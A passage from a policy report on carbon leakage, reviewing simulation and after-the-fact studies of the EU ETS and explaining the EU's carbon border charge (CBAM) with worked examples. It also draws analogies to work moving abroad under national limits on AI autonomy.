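| Europe and China, tax and border charge | 362.8 | 29.4 | 8% | 333.4 |

China makes more than half the world's aluminium and steel, and adding it to the coalition reduces the leakage rate far more than the border charge does. In the larger coalition, the charge lowers the leakage rate but also makes the global emissions cut slightly smaller, because it raises metal prices inside the coalition and plants there produce and emit more. A government that looked only at the leakage rate would miss this. Clausing and colleagues still consider the charge an improvement in one respect, because it reduces the losses to consumers and producers, net of tax revenue, by a larger proportion than it reduces the emissions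 cut.

The border charge gives European producers modest protection. They lose $23.1 billion under the tax alone and $22.1 billion with the charge added, a saving of 4%. Foreign plants with high emissions avoid the charge by selling outside Europe, while cleaner ones sell more of their metal in Europe. This resource shuffling limits the charge's effect.

Rougher data may be good enough for the regulator. When Clausing and colleagues simulated charging imports at the average emissions of their country of origin, the global emissions cut under the European policy rose from 18.5 to 19.5 million tonnes. A country average targets individual plants badly, but it gives a dirty plant less reason to sell elsewhere. A single worldwide average for each metal was too crude and raised the cost of each tonne cut.

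Clausing and colleagues also asked whether border charges would encourage China to tax carbon. Joining Europe's $100 tax would cost China $19.7 billion if neither had a border charge and $18.2 billion if both did, before counting any benefit from lower emissions. This saving is only 7%, and it comes partly from Europe's charge, which makes staying outside less profitable, and partly from China's own, which protects its plants at home. The cost to China per tonne of global emissions avoided falls from $61 to $58, so the charges would change its decision only if it valued avoiding a tonne at between $58 and $61.

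The incentive may be stronger than this calculation suggests, because governments also respond to each other for reasons that a model of two metals leaves out. *Carbon Borders and Global Signals*, a *Resources* article on another simulation, estimates that the EU's charge will cut global emissions 0.2% by 2040 and suggests that the indirect effects may matter far more. Timothé Beaufils of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research led an attempt to model those effects. According to *The ripple effect* in *Crisis Response Journal*, he thinks Brazil and Turkey are already responding to the EU's charge with their own carbon prices.

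All these figures are sensitive to the modellers' assumptions. Four months earlier, in an April 2025 version of their paper, Clausing and colleagues assumed that demand for metal responds much less to price and that plants can reduce their emissions per tonne at no cost. Under those assumptions, the same $100 tax in Europe produced a leakage rate of about 15%, or 9% with a border charge, roughly half the later figures or less. Emissions fell nearly four times as much inside Europe as in the later version, probably because plants could clean up instead of producing less, but rose less than twice as much outside. The border charge also offset 13% of European producers' losses instead of 4%.

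### A small country and a bloc

Unlike Europe, a small open economy cannot affect the world prices of steel and coal, and its leakage rate can be much higher. One estimate for Denmark is about 70%, which means that every 100 tonnes cut there would reduce global emissions by only about 30 tonnes.

The fuel market probably explains little of the difference. In the fuel formula, with d at 0.5 and s at 1, replacing a bloc that burns a fifth of the world's coal with a country that burns almost none raises L only from 29% to 33%. Trade is a more likely explanation. If Danish producers raise their prices, customers can switch to nearby German or Swedish suppliers, who can fill Denmark's small orders without their own costs rising much. If producers across the EU raise their prices, customers have to buy from farther away, and their orders are large enough to push up prices there.

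Denmark shares the EU ETS cap with some of its nearest competitors, so a model that ignored the cap would overstate the climate damage from leakage. A Danish border charge would hardly reduce foreign emissions, because Denmark buys too little to affect production abroad. Denmark therefore has more to gain from persuading its neighbours to adopt the same policy.

### Tariffs that hold a coalition together

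Persuasion is difficult because every country benefits from a stable climate whether or not it helps pay for it, a problem economists call free-riding. The economist William Nordhaus simulated a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Regions choose whether to join a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price. Members put a uniform tariff of a few percent on everything they import from non-members. A region joins if the tariff would cost it more than the carbon price.

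Nordhaus looked for stable coalitions, meaning those that no region would gain by joining or leaving. Without a penalty for staying out, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. With small tariffs on non-members, a large coalition that made deep cuts could be stable. A higher carbon price makes such a coalition harder to sustain, because a region saves more by staying out.

The club tariff differs from a border carbon adjustment in purpose and size. Suppose a country sells the club $100 billion of goods, including 5 million tonnes of steel whose production emits 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. A border charge of $50 per tonne of emissions costs its exporters $600 million if they keep selling the same steel. A 3% tariff on all the goods costs $3 billion if foreign sellers bear all of it. Steelmakers can reduce the carbon charge themselves by cleaning up their plants or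 selling elsewhere, but only their government can end the club tariff, by joining.

The tariff therefore gives governments a much stronger reason to join, and customs officers can collect it without knowing a product's embedded emissions. But it treats clean and dirty mills in a non-member country the same, so it gives individual mills no direct reason to cut emissions. It also affects industries that have nothing to do with carbon, and the coalition would be harder to hold together if non-members retaliated with their own tariffs.

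### What carries over to AI

None of these simulations covers limits on AI autonomy, and a similar model for AI would lack most of its inputs. Trade statistics do not record whether an AI agent prepared accounts or whether a person checked them. Modellers estimate Armington elasticities from past trade, and there is little past trade in work done by autonomous AI. A figure such as 14% or 31% describes tonnes of carbon dioxide in particular industries, so it cannot be used to predict how much bookkeeping would move abroad.

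Another weakness of CGE models, Chen and colleagues point out, is that they often assume capital cannot move between countries, which rules out the relocation of investment. That assumption may be tolerable in a short-run study of steel, but it would matter more for AI because AI work could relocate much sooner.

Two of the effects should still run in the same direction, judging from the structure of the problem. A limit shared by many jurisdictions should drive away less work than one adopted by a single jurisdiction. If California alone required human approval of bookkeeping entries, a client could hire a firm in Nevada, much as a Danish builder can buy German cement. If the whole United States and the EU had the same rule, the client would have fewer places to go. As with China and steel, the amount of work driven away would also depend heavily on whether the coalition included the countries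 best able to take over the work. One large supplier outside it might undermine the limit, because a software firm can take on new customers faster than a steel mill can, if it can get the computing power.

Leakage should also depend on how easily foreign services can replace domestic ones. Routine bookkeeping from two competent firms is nearly interchangeable, whereas a foreign firm cannot easily replace a lawyer who is licensed to appear in a local court. A legislature could therefore expect domestic firms to lose more business from a limit on bookkeeping than from an equally expensive limit on courtroom work. AI may also make foreign services easier to substitute over time, for instance by translating documents well enough that clients no longer need a firm that works in their own language.

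For AI, Nordhaus's tariff has one advantage over a charge based on how each service was produced, because nobody would have to find out whether a person had supervised the work. But a club needs a common minimum that members can check. Carbon prices are easy to compare, whereas two countries could both require human approval and mean very different things by it.

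## Studies of what firms did after carbon pricing began

Since the EU ETS began in 2005, economists have been able to check predictions of leakage against what European firms did. The system covers only installations above a certain capacity, so two firms in the same industry may differ mainly in whether they need permits. Many studies compare how such firms changed over time. If regulated firms cut their emissions by 20% while similar unregulated firms cut theirs by 6%, economists attribute the difference of 14 percentage points to the policy. A recession that hits both groups equally doesn't affect this difference.

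### Emissions and output inside firms

*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) links tax, customs and energy records for 4,201 French manufacturers, 252 of them in the EU ETS. It matches regulated firms with similar unregulated ones and follows both groups to 2012. The EU ETS reduced the regulated firms' emissions by about 14% in its first phase (2005 to 2007) and 16% in its second (2008 to 2012). The study detected no loss of jobs or value added, and no increase in imported inputs or in the carbon content of imports. The regulated firms also seem to have added 8% to 10% more capital than the others, though this estimate is less certain. They apparently bought cleaner equipment rather than carbon-intensive parts from abroad.

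A multinational could respond differently, because it can move production to plants it already has in other countries. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, of which 261 had installations in the EU ETS. The data came from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that asks companies, on behalf of investors, how much they emit in each region. If regulated companies had moved emissions out of Europe, Europe's share of their total emissions should have fallen faster than it did at other companies.

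Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that carbon pricing in Europe did not lead multinational companies to shift emissions abroad, even in the industries the European Commission considers most at risk. They rule out a leakage rate above 14%. Regulated companies also cut emissions outside Europe, perhaps because they installed the same cleaner technology everywhere. The companies reported their own figures, but those for Europe closely matched the emissions that outside auditors had verified. A more serious limitation is that the study covers only movement within a company. If a European steelmaker lost orders to an unrelated Turkish one, the extra Turkish emissions would not appear in the data.

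### Trade flows

Trade statistics can show orders lost to unrelated firms. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) calculated the value and embodied carbon of goods traded by European manufacturers and found no evidence that the EU ETS had caused leakage. A lack of variation in costs does not seem to explain this result. Their early conference abstract, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, reported that the cost of embedded carbon ranged from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price, yet found no link between that cost and reliance on imports.

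Other studies have found small effects. Chen and colleagues, whose review of simulations appeared in the previous section, also reviewed after-the-fact studies. They cite a 2024 paper by Wang and Kuusi that used newer data on the carbon in imports and found a little leakage.

Carbon prices were low for most of the years these studies cover, so *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, used energy prices instead. A fuel tax raises a steelmaker's costs much as a carbon price does, and energy prices vary far more. In 2015, energy cost an average of $677 per tonne of oil equivalent in Sweden and $275 in the United States. Using data on 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015, Misch and Wingender estimated that a 10% rise in a sector's energy price cuts its emissions by about 5.2% and the carbon embodied in its exports by about 3.2%,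 but has almost no effect on imports.

These figures can be turned into a leakage rate on the assumption that foreigners' consumption still involves as much carbon as before. Foreign producers must then emit whatever the home country stops exporting, plus anything extra that it imports. In Austria, a 10% rise in energy prices would cut emissions by 1.7 million tonnes, reduce the carbon in exports by 0.6 million and add 0.05 million to the carbon in imports, which gives a leakage rate of about 38%. The average across countries is 25%. The rate is 7% for the United States, 15% for 15 western European countries taken together, and 24% for Denmark, about a third of the simulated Danish figure in the previous section.

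The assumption probably makes these rates too high. If an Austrian mill keeps all its foreign customers but burns less fuel per tonne of steel, the carbon in its exports falls, and the formula counts this as leakage although no foreign mill has produced more. Misch and Wingender themselves find that higher energy prices lead industries to use less energy. But their method leaves out leakage through the world fuel market, and including it would raise the rates.

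### Investment and electricity

Studies of investment give clearer signs that firms moved activity abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues summarise two of them. Koch and Basse Mama found that the EU ETS led German multinationals to invest more abroad, but a small group of firms with relatively little heavy equipment accounted for the effect. Borghesi, Franco and Marin found that Italian firms in the EU ETS opened slightly more foreign subsidiaries, and that the effect on their foreign subsidiaries' output was larger, especially in industries that trade a lot.

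Chen and colleagues pooled the after-the-fact studies they judged to have a low risk of bias. A positive number in the table means that activity outside the regulated area increased.

| Outcome | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| International trade | 0.03 | -0.03 to 0.09 |
| Emissions moved within firms | 0.04 | -0.02 to 0.10 |
| Power generation in neighbouring US states, all fuels | 0.22 | -0.03 to 0.46 |
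| Power generation in neighbouring US states, coal only | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| Investment outside the regulated area | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

These figures are in different units and are not leakage rates, so they don't show that investment leaks 30 times as much as trade. It is more useful to compare whether each interval excludes zero. The investment interval clearly does, although it is based on only four studies. Some of those studies count foreign subsidiaries, which is a poor measure of emissions. A German company may open a plant in Brazil to serve Brazilian customers, and the count doesn't measure how much the plant emits.

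The Chinese results are more surprising. Before its national scheme, China ran pilot permit schemes in several regions, where the price averaged only about $5 a tonne. Within three or four years, regulated firms had invested more in other parts of China and abroad. According to Chen and colleagues, two studies also found that firms transferred emissions to sister companies outside the schemes. In contrast, firms in Japan's Tokyo and Saitama schemes also cut emissions at their unregulated sites.

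In the United States, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) requires power plants in some north-eastern states to hold permits. These plants generated less, and their states bought more electricity from neighbours, mainly from efficient gas plants. If a gas plant outside RGGI that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour replaces the output of a coal plant inside RGGI that emits 1 tonne, the leakage rate is 40%, but total emissions still fall by 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Cheap gas would have caused some of this shift without a carbon price. One study that Chen and colleagues cite attributes more of the growth in gas use to falling gas prices than to RGGI.

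### Why most studies find less than the simulations predict

The results differ partly because the two kinds of study measure different things. A fall in the world price of coal affects regulated and unregulated firms alike, so comparing them cannot detect its effect. Leakage through the fuel market could be as large as the simulations predict without appearing in any study of firms. It would also continue at higher carbon prices.

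Many of the studies are also too imprecise to rule out the losses that simulations predict. Colmer and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the change in value added runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 12% in the first phase, and from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 29% in the second. The CGE models in Branger and Quirion's review predicted an average loss of only 2% of heavy industry's output, which is too small for estimates this imprecise to detect. The average simulated leakage rate in that review was 14%, the same as the highest rate that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could not rule out. This imprecision is not a reason to expect leakage either to grow or to stay small.

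#### Explanations that imply more leakage as prices rise

The permit price rose above €30 in the first phase of the EU ETS. It halved in April 2006, when firms turned out to have more permits than they needed, and was close to zero by the end of 2007. It returned to €30 in 2008, then fell to between €8 and €15 for the rest of the second phase. In Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' sample, the price averaged about €10.

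The steel example from earlier sections shows why a low carbon price might cause no leakage. Before any carbon cost, home steel costs $600 a tonne and foreign steel $640. The home mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, so a carbon price of $10 raises its cost to $620, and it keeps its customers. It starts to lose them once the carbon price passes $20. A study done at $10 would correctly find no leakage, but it would not show what happens at $50. Real industries have many mills with different costs, so leakage would increase more gradually as the carbon price rose.

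Low carbon prices cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese firms moved investment when the price was about $5 a tonne. But moving production to another province is easier than moving it to another continent, and Chen and colleagues suggest that regional schemes may therefore leak more than national ones.

European manufacturers also received most of their permits free. Joltreau and Sommerfeld (2017), in *Why Does Emissions Trading under the EU ETS Not Affect Firms' Competitiveness?*, report that governments auctioned permits for only 0.13% of emissions in the first phase, and that in 2005 they gave out permits for 95 million tonnes more than firms emitted. But Joltreau and Sommerfeld hesitate to attribute the lack of harm to free permits, because a plant that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it. Free permits do more to keep production in place when the number a plant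 receives depends on how much it makes or on whether it stays open.

The EU is now withdrawing the free permits, and the German Environment Agency (2026) points out that CBAM does not protect exporters. If Misch and Wingender are right that leakage occurs mainly through exports, studies from the years of generous free allocation probably understate future leakage.

Existing factories delay leakage too. Suppose $100 of the home mill's $600 cost repays the cost of building it. The owner cannot recover that money by closing the mill, so continuing to operate costs $500. A carbon cost of $100 raises this to $600, still below the foreign price of $640, so the owner keeps the mill open. When the furnace wears out, a new one has to cover its full cost of $700, and the owner may build it abroad. Leakage of this kind would appear in investment years before it appeared in trade. The pooled results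 roughly fit this pattern, although few of the studies follow firms for long enough to confirm it.

#### Explanations that imply little leakage even at high prices

Energy is a small part of most manufacturers' total costs. Joltreau and Sommerfeld suggest that this limits the effect of the EU ETS, and it should still do so as the carbon price rises. A company that assembles machine tools will not relocate over a slightly higher electricity bill. The argument is much weaker for steel and cement, which produce a large share of industrial emissions.

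Transport costs will not disappear either. If freight adds $30 a tonne, foreign steel costs $670, and the home mill keeps its customers up to a carbon price of $35 instead of $20. Freight therefore prevents leakage only up to a certain carbon price, which is higher for heavy, cheap products. Some firms can also pass the carbon cost on to their customers, as power companies did, if foreign rivals cannot easily reach those customers.

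Investment in cleaner equipment could reduce leakage as carbon prices rise. Colmer and colleagues explain their results with a model in which a firm can pay a fixed sum for technology that cuts its energy use and running costs. At a low carbon price the purchase is not worthwhile, so the firm pays for its emissions and produces less. At a higher price it buys the equipment and may end up producing more. In Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' model, leakage returns if the price rises higher still, because so much production leaves Europe that cleaner plants there are no longer worth the investment.

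For heavy industry, the reasons to expect more leakage look stronger than the reasons against it. Free permits are ending and furnaces will wear out, while nobody knows how many more clean investments will pay for themselves. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues limit their conclusion to "modest differences in carbon prices".

Electricity is a partial test of whether these frictions matter. Transmission lines already connect RGGI states to their neighbours' power plants, so generation can move across the boundary without new factories or shipping. Chen and colleagues find that simulations and measurements of leakage broadly agree for interstate electricity but often disagree for goods. This is some evidence that high moving costs have limited leakage in other industries, and that the simulations don't simply exaggerate it.

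### Factories and software

None of these studies covers AI, so what follows extrapolates from the carbon evidence. The table compares what might keep a steel plant from leaving a jurisdiction that prices carbon with what might keep an AI-based service from leaving one that limits AI autonomy.

| Friction | Steel plant | AI service reached over a network |
|---|---|---|
| Money already spent | A furnace that runs for decades | Often little, if the firm rents its computing |
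| Time needed to move | Years | Perhaps days or weeks, if computing is available |
| Delivery | Freight on every tonne | Almost free |
| Customers | Often buy a standard grade | May want someone they know and trust |
| Licences | Seldom tie the seller to the buyer's country | Often do in law, medicine and auditing |
| Data rules | Hardly matter | May restrict sending records abroad |
| Local staff | Run the plant | May need to meet clients or inspect premises |

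The first three frictions did much to keep factories from moving, but they are weak for software, so low measured carbon leakage is poor evidence that AI leakage would be low. The closer precedents are electricity, which also moves over an existing network, and the German firms with little heavy equipment, which were the ones that invested abroad.

A limit on AI autonomy may also raise the cost of a product by a larger percentage than a carbon price does. A carbon price of $10 added about 3% to the cost of the home mill's steel. Suppose an AI agent can keep a small company's accounts for $20 a month in computing, and a limit requires a bookkeeper earning $40 an hour to approve each entry. If approval takes two hours a month, the monthly cost rises from $20 to $100. A foreign firm not subject to the limit can still do the work for about $20.

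Whether the client leaves depends on how much it values a local firm. A client that would pay an extra $50 a month for someone who knows the local tax rules and answers the phone will stay if approval takes one hour and the price difference is $40, but leave if approval takes two hours and the difference is $80. As with the steel mill, a small cost might move nobody, while a larger one moves many clients at once. A government that sees no effect from a light rule therefore cannot assume that a stricter one would be harmless too.

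Licences and data rules may hold firms in place better than trust does, because a foreign competitor cannot get around them by charging less. If the law requires a locally licensed auditor to sign a company's accounts, a foreign software firm cannot take the client without one. But the auditor could keep the office and licence at home and pay a foreign firm to run the AI agents that prepare the audit file. The Italian firms in Borghesi, Franco and Marin's study did something similar on a larger scale. They opened few new subsidiaries abroad but produced more in the ones they already had. A limit on AI autonomy could likewise send autonomous work abroad even if very few firms relocated.

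Economists might struggle to detect whether a unilateral limit on AI autonomy shifts activity abroad. The studies of the EU ETS used a public register of verified emissions and compared regulated firms with smaller ones that the scheme left out. AI has no comparable register, and a limit that applied to every firm in a jurisdiction would leave no unregulated local firms for comparison. Researchers would have to compare jurisdictions instead, as Misch and Wingender did with energy prices, and would first need a way to measure how much each country's rule costs.

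## The European Union's carbon border charge in operation

CBAM is replacing the free permits that European heavy industry received in most of the years those studies cover.

European governments took a long time to accept a border charge. *The European Union's CBAM* (Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz, 2024) traces serious interest to 2001, when the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, and France began to argue that such countries should bear a share of the cost. The Commission drafted a law in 2007, and members of the European Parliament tried again in 2016. Both attempts failed, largely because officials feared lawsuits and damage to climate negotiations. The EU had already tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions and had retreated after a diplomatic row. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, revived the idea in 2019.

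| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The CBAM regulation becomes law |
| October 2023 | Importers start to report embedded emissions, without paying |
| January 2026 | Imports start to incur the charge |
| 1 February 2027 | The EU starts selling certificates for 2026 imports |
| 30 September 2027 | The first annual declarations and certificates are due |
| 1 January 2028 | 417 more products join the scheme, if the EU adopts the deal of December 2026 |
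| End of 2034 | Free permits for the covered industries end |

Mehling and colleagues report that technical faults during the trial period forced the Commission to extend the first reporting deadline, and that importers had filed only a small fraction of the expected reports by the original date. According to EY's *European Commission publishes provisional Implementing Acts and their Annexes regarding CBAM* (2025), the Commission published the detailed rules, in 11 legal acts and 13 supporting documents, only two weeks before the charge took effect.

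### One shipment of steel

Suppose a German wholesaler bought 1,000 tonnes of steel from a Turkish mill in 2026. The procedure below is real, but the figures for emissions, permits and prices are illustrative.

The wholesaler, not the mill, has to account for the emissions, and needs official authorisation as a "declarant" to do so. Anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year is exempt, according to *CBAM extension to downstream products*, a European Parliament briefing (Delivorias, 2026). *Is the EU CBAM drifting off the climate policy track?* (2026), by the environmental policy institute IEEP, cites Commission estimates that this exempts about 90% of importers while keeping about 99% of the emissions in the scheme. A few large buyers evidently account for nearly all the trade in basic materials.

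The wholesaler then needs the mill's emissions figures. Moore (2026), in *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments*, explains that importers must identify the plant and the technology that made the goods. For steel, the charge covers only the plant's direct emissions, but for cement and fertiliser it also covers emissions from generating the plant's electricity. An independent accredited verifier must confirm the figures. Suppose the verifier confirms 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, or 2,400 tonnes for the shipment.

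If the mill doesn't supply verified data, the wholesaler has to use a default value. MMTA's *EU adopts a CBAM package ahead of Jan 2026 implementation*, a metals trade association's summary, says the default values are set high to encourage exact reporting. The Commission adds a mark-up to them of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% in 2028. If the default value for this steel were 2.6 tonnes of emissions per tonne, the 2026 mark-up would raise it to 2.86, and the shipment would count as 2,860 tonnes of emissions.

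Measuring emissions also costs money, which matters most to small exporters. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), a report from the climate think tank Sandbag, estimates that a Chinese firm selling the EU less than 550 tonnes of flat steel in 2026 may find it cheaper to use default values. The threshold falls to 350 tonnes by 2034.

The wholesaler next subtracts an allowance for the permits that EU mills still receive free. Otherwise importers would pay for emissions that EU mills do not pay for. If EU mills receive 1.5 free permits per tonne of steel, the wholesaler deducts 1,500 tonnes of emissions. The deduction shrinks as the EU withdraws the free permits.

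An importer may also deduct a carbon price paid in Turkey, under rules the Commission set only in November 2026 (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). The deduction covers what the producer actually paid, minus free permits, refunds and other compensation, and an independent certifier has to confirm the amount. Suppose the Turkish mill received half its permits free and paid €20 a tonne for the other 1,200, or €24,000 in total. If a CBAM certificate costs €80, the importer owes 300 fewer certificates. An importer who uses default values for emissions has to use the Commission's default figure for the Turkish carbon price instead of the actual payment.

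| Step | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Embedded emissions (1,000 × 2.4) | 2,400 |
| Less allowance for free permits (1,000 × 1.5) | −1,500 |
| Less carbon price paid in Turkey (€24,000 ÷ €80) | −300 |
| Certificates due | 600 |

The wholesaler therefore owes €48,000, or €48 per tonne of steel. Without free permits in the EU, the same shipment would need 2,100 certificates and the charge would be €168 per tonne, so an importer in the early years pays only part of the eventual charge.

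No importer has paid anything yet. Silva (2026) describes the procedure in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. Each certificate covers one tonne of emissions. The Commission sets a price for each quarter of 2026 and will set one each week from 2027. The wholesaler can buy certificates for its 2026 imports from 1 February 2027, and must file a declaration and hand them over by 30 September. From 2027, importers must also hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least half the emissions from their imports so far that year, which stops them from leaving the whole bill until the following year. The wholesaler can sell back surplus 2026 certificates until 31 October 2027, and the Commission cancels any left over on 1 November.

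### Steel that arrives as something else

The charge applies only to products whose customs codes are on the EU's list. When the Turkish mill sends plain steel, the importer pays. If a Turkish factory first turns that steel into industrial radiators, and radiators are not on the list, the importer pays nothing, even though making the steel released just as much carbon dioxide.

A European radiator factory cannot avoid the carbon cost, because the price of European steel increasingly includes the cost of permits and the price of imported steel includes the border charge. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) calls this a "dual cost-push". At €168 per tonne of steel, a European factory that uses 10,000 tonnes a year would pay about €1.7 million more than its Turkish rival. CBAM protects steelmakers by raising costs for their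 customers, who may then buy components abroad or move their factories there.

Makers of home appliances and other equipment anticipated this problem. In Pneurop's *Joint statement CBAM* (2022), they argued that the regulation's rules against circumvention would not help, because those rules cover only trade that has no good economic reason except avoiding the charge. The rules might apply to a trader who has steel cut and drilled in Turkey just to change its customs code, but not to a company that actually moves its radiator production from Italy to Turkey.

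### The deal of December 2026

In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding about 180 "downstream" products, meaning goods made from materials the scheme already covered. On 1 December 2026 the Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, provisionally agreed to add 417 products from 1 January 2028, though both still have to adopt the deal formally.

EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) gives three tests for choosing the products. The carbon cost must be at least 5% of the product's cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and emissions from making the product must reach at least 150,000 tonnes. For example, if a €300 gas cylinder and a €2,000 machine each contain 100 kilograms of steel with embedded emissions of 240 kilograms, the carbon cost of each is about €19 at €80 a tonne. That is 6%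 of the cylinder's cost but only 1% of the machine's, so only the cylinder passes the cost test.

On average, steel and aluminium make up almost 80% of the downstream goods chosen for the extension of the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). The extension would raise the annual value of imports under CBAM from €111 billion to €265 billion. The Commission will review the list of goods every year from 2028 for further gaps, according to *EU reaches long-awaited deal on CBAM extension to downstream goods* (Silva, 2026).

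Covering more products also means covering more importers, many of whom buy small amounts. IEEP points out that the EU designed its 50-tonne exemption for trade in basic materials and may have to rethink it. A company that imports 40 tonnes of steel door fittings a year would be exempt, and if many companies did the same, the extension would miss much of the trade it is meant to cover.

The deal gives the Commission more power over companies that try to avoid the charge. Delivorias describes two of the measures in the original proposal. Officials could demand evidence that goods came from the plant named in the declaration. The law would also treat it as circumvention if a company artificially rearranged its supply chain to get a lower default value, for instance by routing steel through a country that has one.

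Negotiators also restored an "emergency brake" that Parliament had rejected in September. It would let the Commission suspend the charge on a product whose price had risen too far. According to an analyst at the data company CarbonChain, cited by Silva (2026) in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, the price must stay 62% above the five-year average import price for six months, and the Commission can use the brake for at most one year in ten. If fertiliser had averaged €400 a tonne, its price would have to stay above about €650.

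The brake was a response to farmers' complaints about fertiliser prices. Companies investing in clean hydrogen, ammonia, steel and fertiliser asked the EU to drop it because, according to Delivorias, they thought it would undermine confidence in such investments. A cleaner plant's advantage comes from the carbon cost its rivals pay, so it disappears when the charge is suspended. The high trigger should make suspensions rare, but prices are most likely to reach it during a crisis, when governments are under the most pressure to use the brake.

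Accounts of the deal describe no export rebate or other help for exporters. The Commission separately proposed a Temporary Decarbonisation Fund, to be financed by a quarter of CBAM revenue. Talwaria's *EU Strengthens CBAM Rules* puts the fund at about €600 million. IEEP notes that the Commission presented it as a response to exporters' problems, but that the proposal never mentions exports in more than 40 pages. Firms that sell little abroad could also claim money, so IEEP sees the fund as another public subsidy, much like the free permits. Parliament's environment committee backed a fund for industry in July 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs strengthen the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism and close loopholes* (2026).

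### Preventing leakage or protecting industry

Two weeks before the deal, the Centre for European Reform's *Where extending the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism does – and does not – make sense* (2026) argued that the EU should add only some of the products under discussion. The think tank accepts the case for adding goods that European factories make from a lot of steel or aluminium, since higher material costs could drive that production abroad, and for closing loopholes for steel that firms process offshore. But the EU already imports most of its supply of some products, and others contain little carbon-intensive material. Charging for those would do little to reduce leakage, while raising prices, adding paperwork and making CBAM harder to defend under trade law.

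The 5% cost test seems to address part of this objection, because it should exclude products with little steel. The import test does not address the rest, because it sets a minimum share for imports but no maximum. A product that comes almost entirely from abroad could therefore qualify, even though Europe has little production left to lose. How often this happens will depend on the list of 417 products, which the EU had not published at the time of the deal.

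Alexander Julius, who heads EUROMETAL, an association of steel distributors, supports the extension. He argues that Europe chose to raise the cost of steel and must do the same for goods made of it, or lose the manufacturers that compete with imports. If those manufacturers leave, European steelmakers lose customers, and the steel in the imported goods may come from dirtier mills. This is a good argument for gas cylinders, but it weakens as steel becomes a smaller part of the product.

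Some manufacturers do not want the protection. Makers of farm machinery, municipal equipment, cars and car parts asked for a gradual extension because their components pass through many suppliers. Where reliable data is missing, they would have to use default values, which may overstate emissions and raise their costs. A European tractor maker that imports parts buys from the newly protected industries, just as the radiator factory buys from the steel mill.

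Each extension therefore creates a new boundary. The original proposal covered car doors, according to IEEP, but left out passenger cars, according to IISD's *EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism Is Set to Get Bigger*. Under those rules, a European carmaker would pay the charge on an imported door, while a foreign carmaker could ship the same door into the EU on a finished car without paying it.

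### Selling Europe the clean steel

Foreign producers can also reduce the charge without changing their product or their emissions. Suppose a country has two steel mills that each make 1 million tonnes a year. The coal-based mill emits 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the electric mill emits 0.4. Before the charge, the coal-based mill sells 500,000 tonnes to the EU. Afterwards, the electric mill takes over those orders, and the coal-based mill supplies the electric mill's former customers at home.

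| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions embedded in steel sold to the EU | 1.2 million tonnes | 0.2 million tonnes |
| Charge at €80 a tonne, before deductions | €96 million | €16 million |
| Emissions from both mills | 2.8 million tonnes | 2.8 million tonnes |

This is resource shuffling. The carbon content of imports from that country would fall by more than 80% in European statistics, but total carbon dioxide emissions would not change.

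China has plenty of room to send its cleanest steel to Europe. Neder reports that the flat steel China sells to the EU under CBAM is only 0.8% of what it makes, so a few of its cleanest plants could nearly fill the European orders. Neder estimates that CBAM fees on China's exports would reach €1,385 million a year by 2034 if the exports had the national average emissions, but €303 million if China reserved its cleanest output for Europe.

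Chinese exporters could even profit from the change. As European mills lose their free permits, steel prices in Europe should rise, and foreign sellers receive the higher price too. Neder's figures imply that this is worth €450 million a year to Chinese exporters. They would still face a net cost of €935 million at average emissions, but would gain €147 million with the cleanest output.

According to Mehling and colleagues, the Commission's impact assessment cited an estimate that shuffling could affect up to 80% of covered goods, but left the effect out of its main modelling because it was too uncertain. They also cite research suggesting that avoidance cancelled out nearly all the environmental benefit of California's charge on imported electricity. Electricity is easier to reassign than steel, though, because a power company can change on paper which plant it buys from.

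The December deal strengthens the Commission's ability to act against what the Council calls "harmful" resource shuffling. Enforcement will be hard, because the electric mill in the example has reported its emissions accurately. According to IEEP, the French government favoured a broad use of default values, though mainly to prevent fraud. A single value for every mill in a country would remove the gain from swapping orders, but it would not reward a mill for cutting its emissions. The tariff that Campolmi and colleagues propose has the same drawback.

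### Carbon prices in other countries

Mehling and colleagues doubt that CBAM will do much to prevent leakage. They see little evidence of leakage so far, and they expect avoidance, legal disputes and administrative trouble to weaken the charge if leakage grows. They think CBAM has encouraged other countries to adopt their own carbon prices, and that this may be its main achievement.

They attribute this mostly to Article 9 of the regulation, which lets importers deduct carbon prices paid abroad. In the shipment example, once the EU's free permits are phased out, the Turkish government collects €24,000 from the mill and the EU collects €168,000 from the importer. If Turkey charged €80 on all 2,400 tonnes, it would collect the whole €192,000 and the EU would collect nothing. The steel would cost the same to supply either way, so a finance ministry that had opposed a carbon price as a burden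 on exporters now has a reason to want one.

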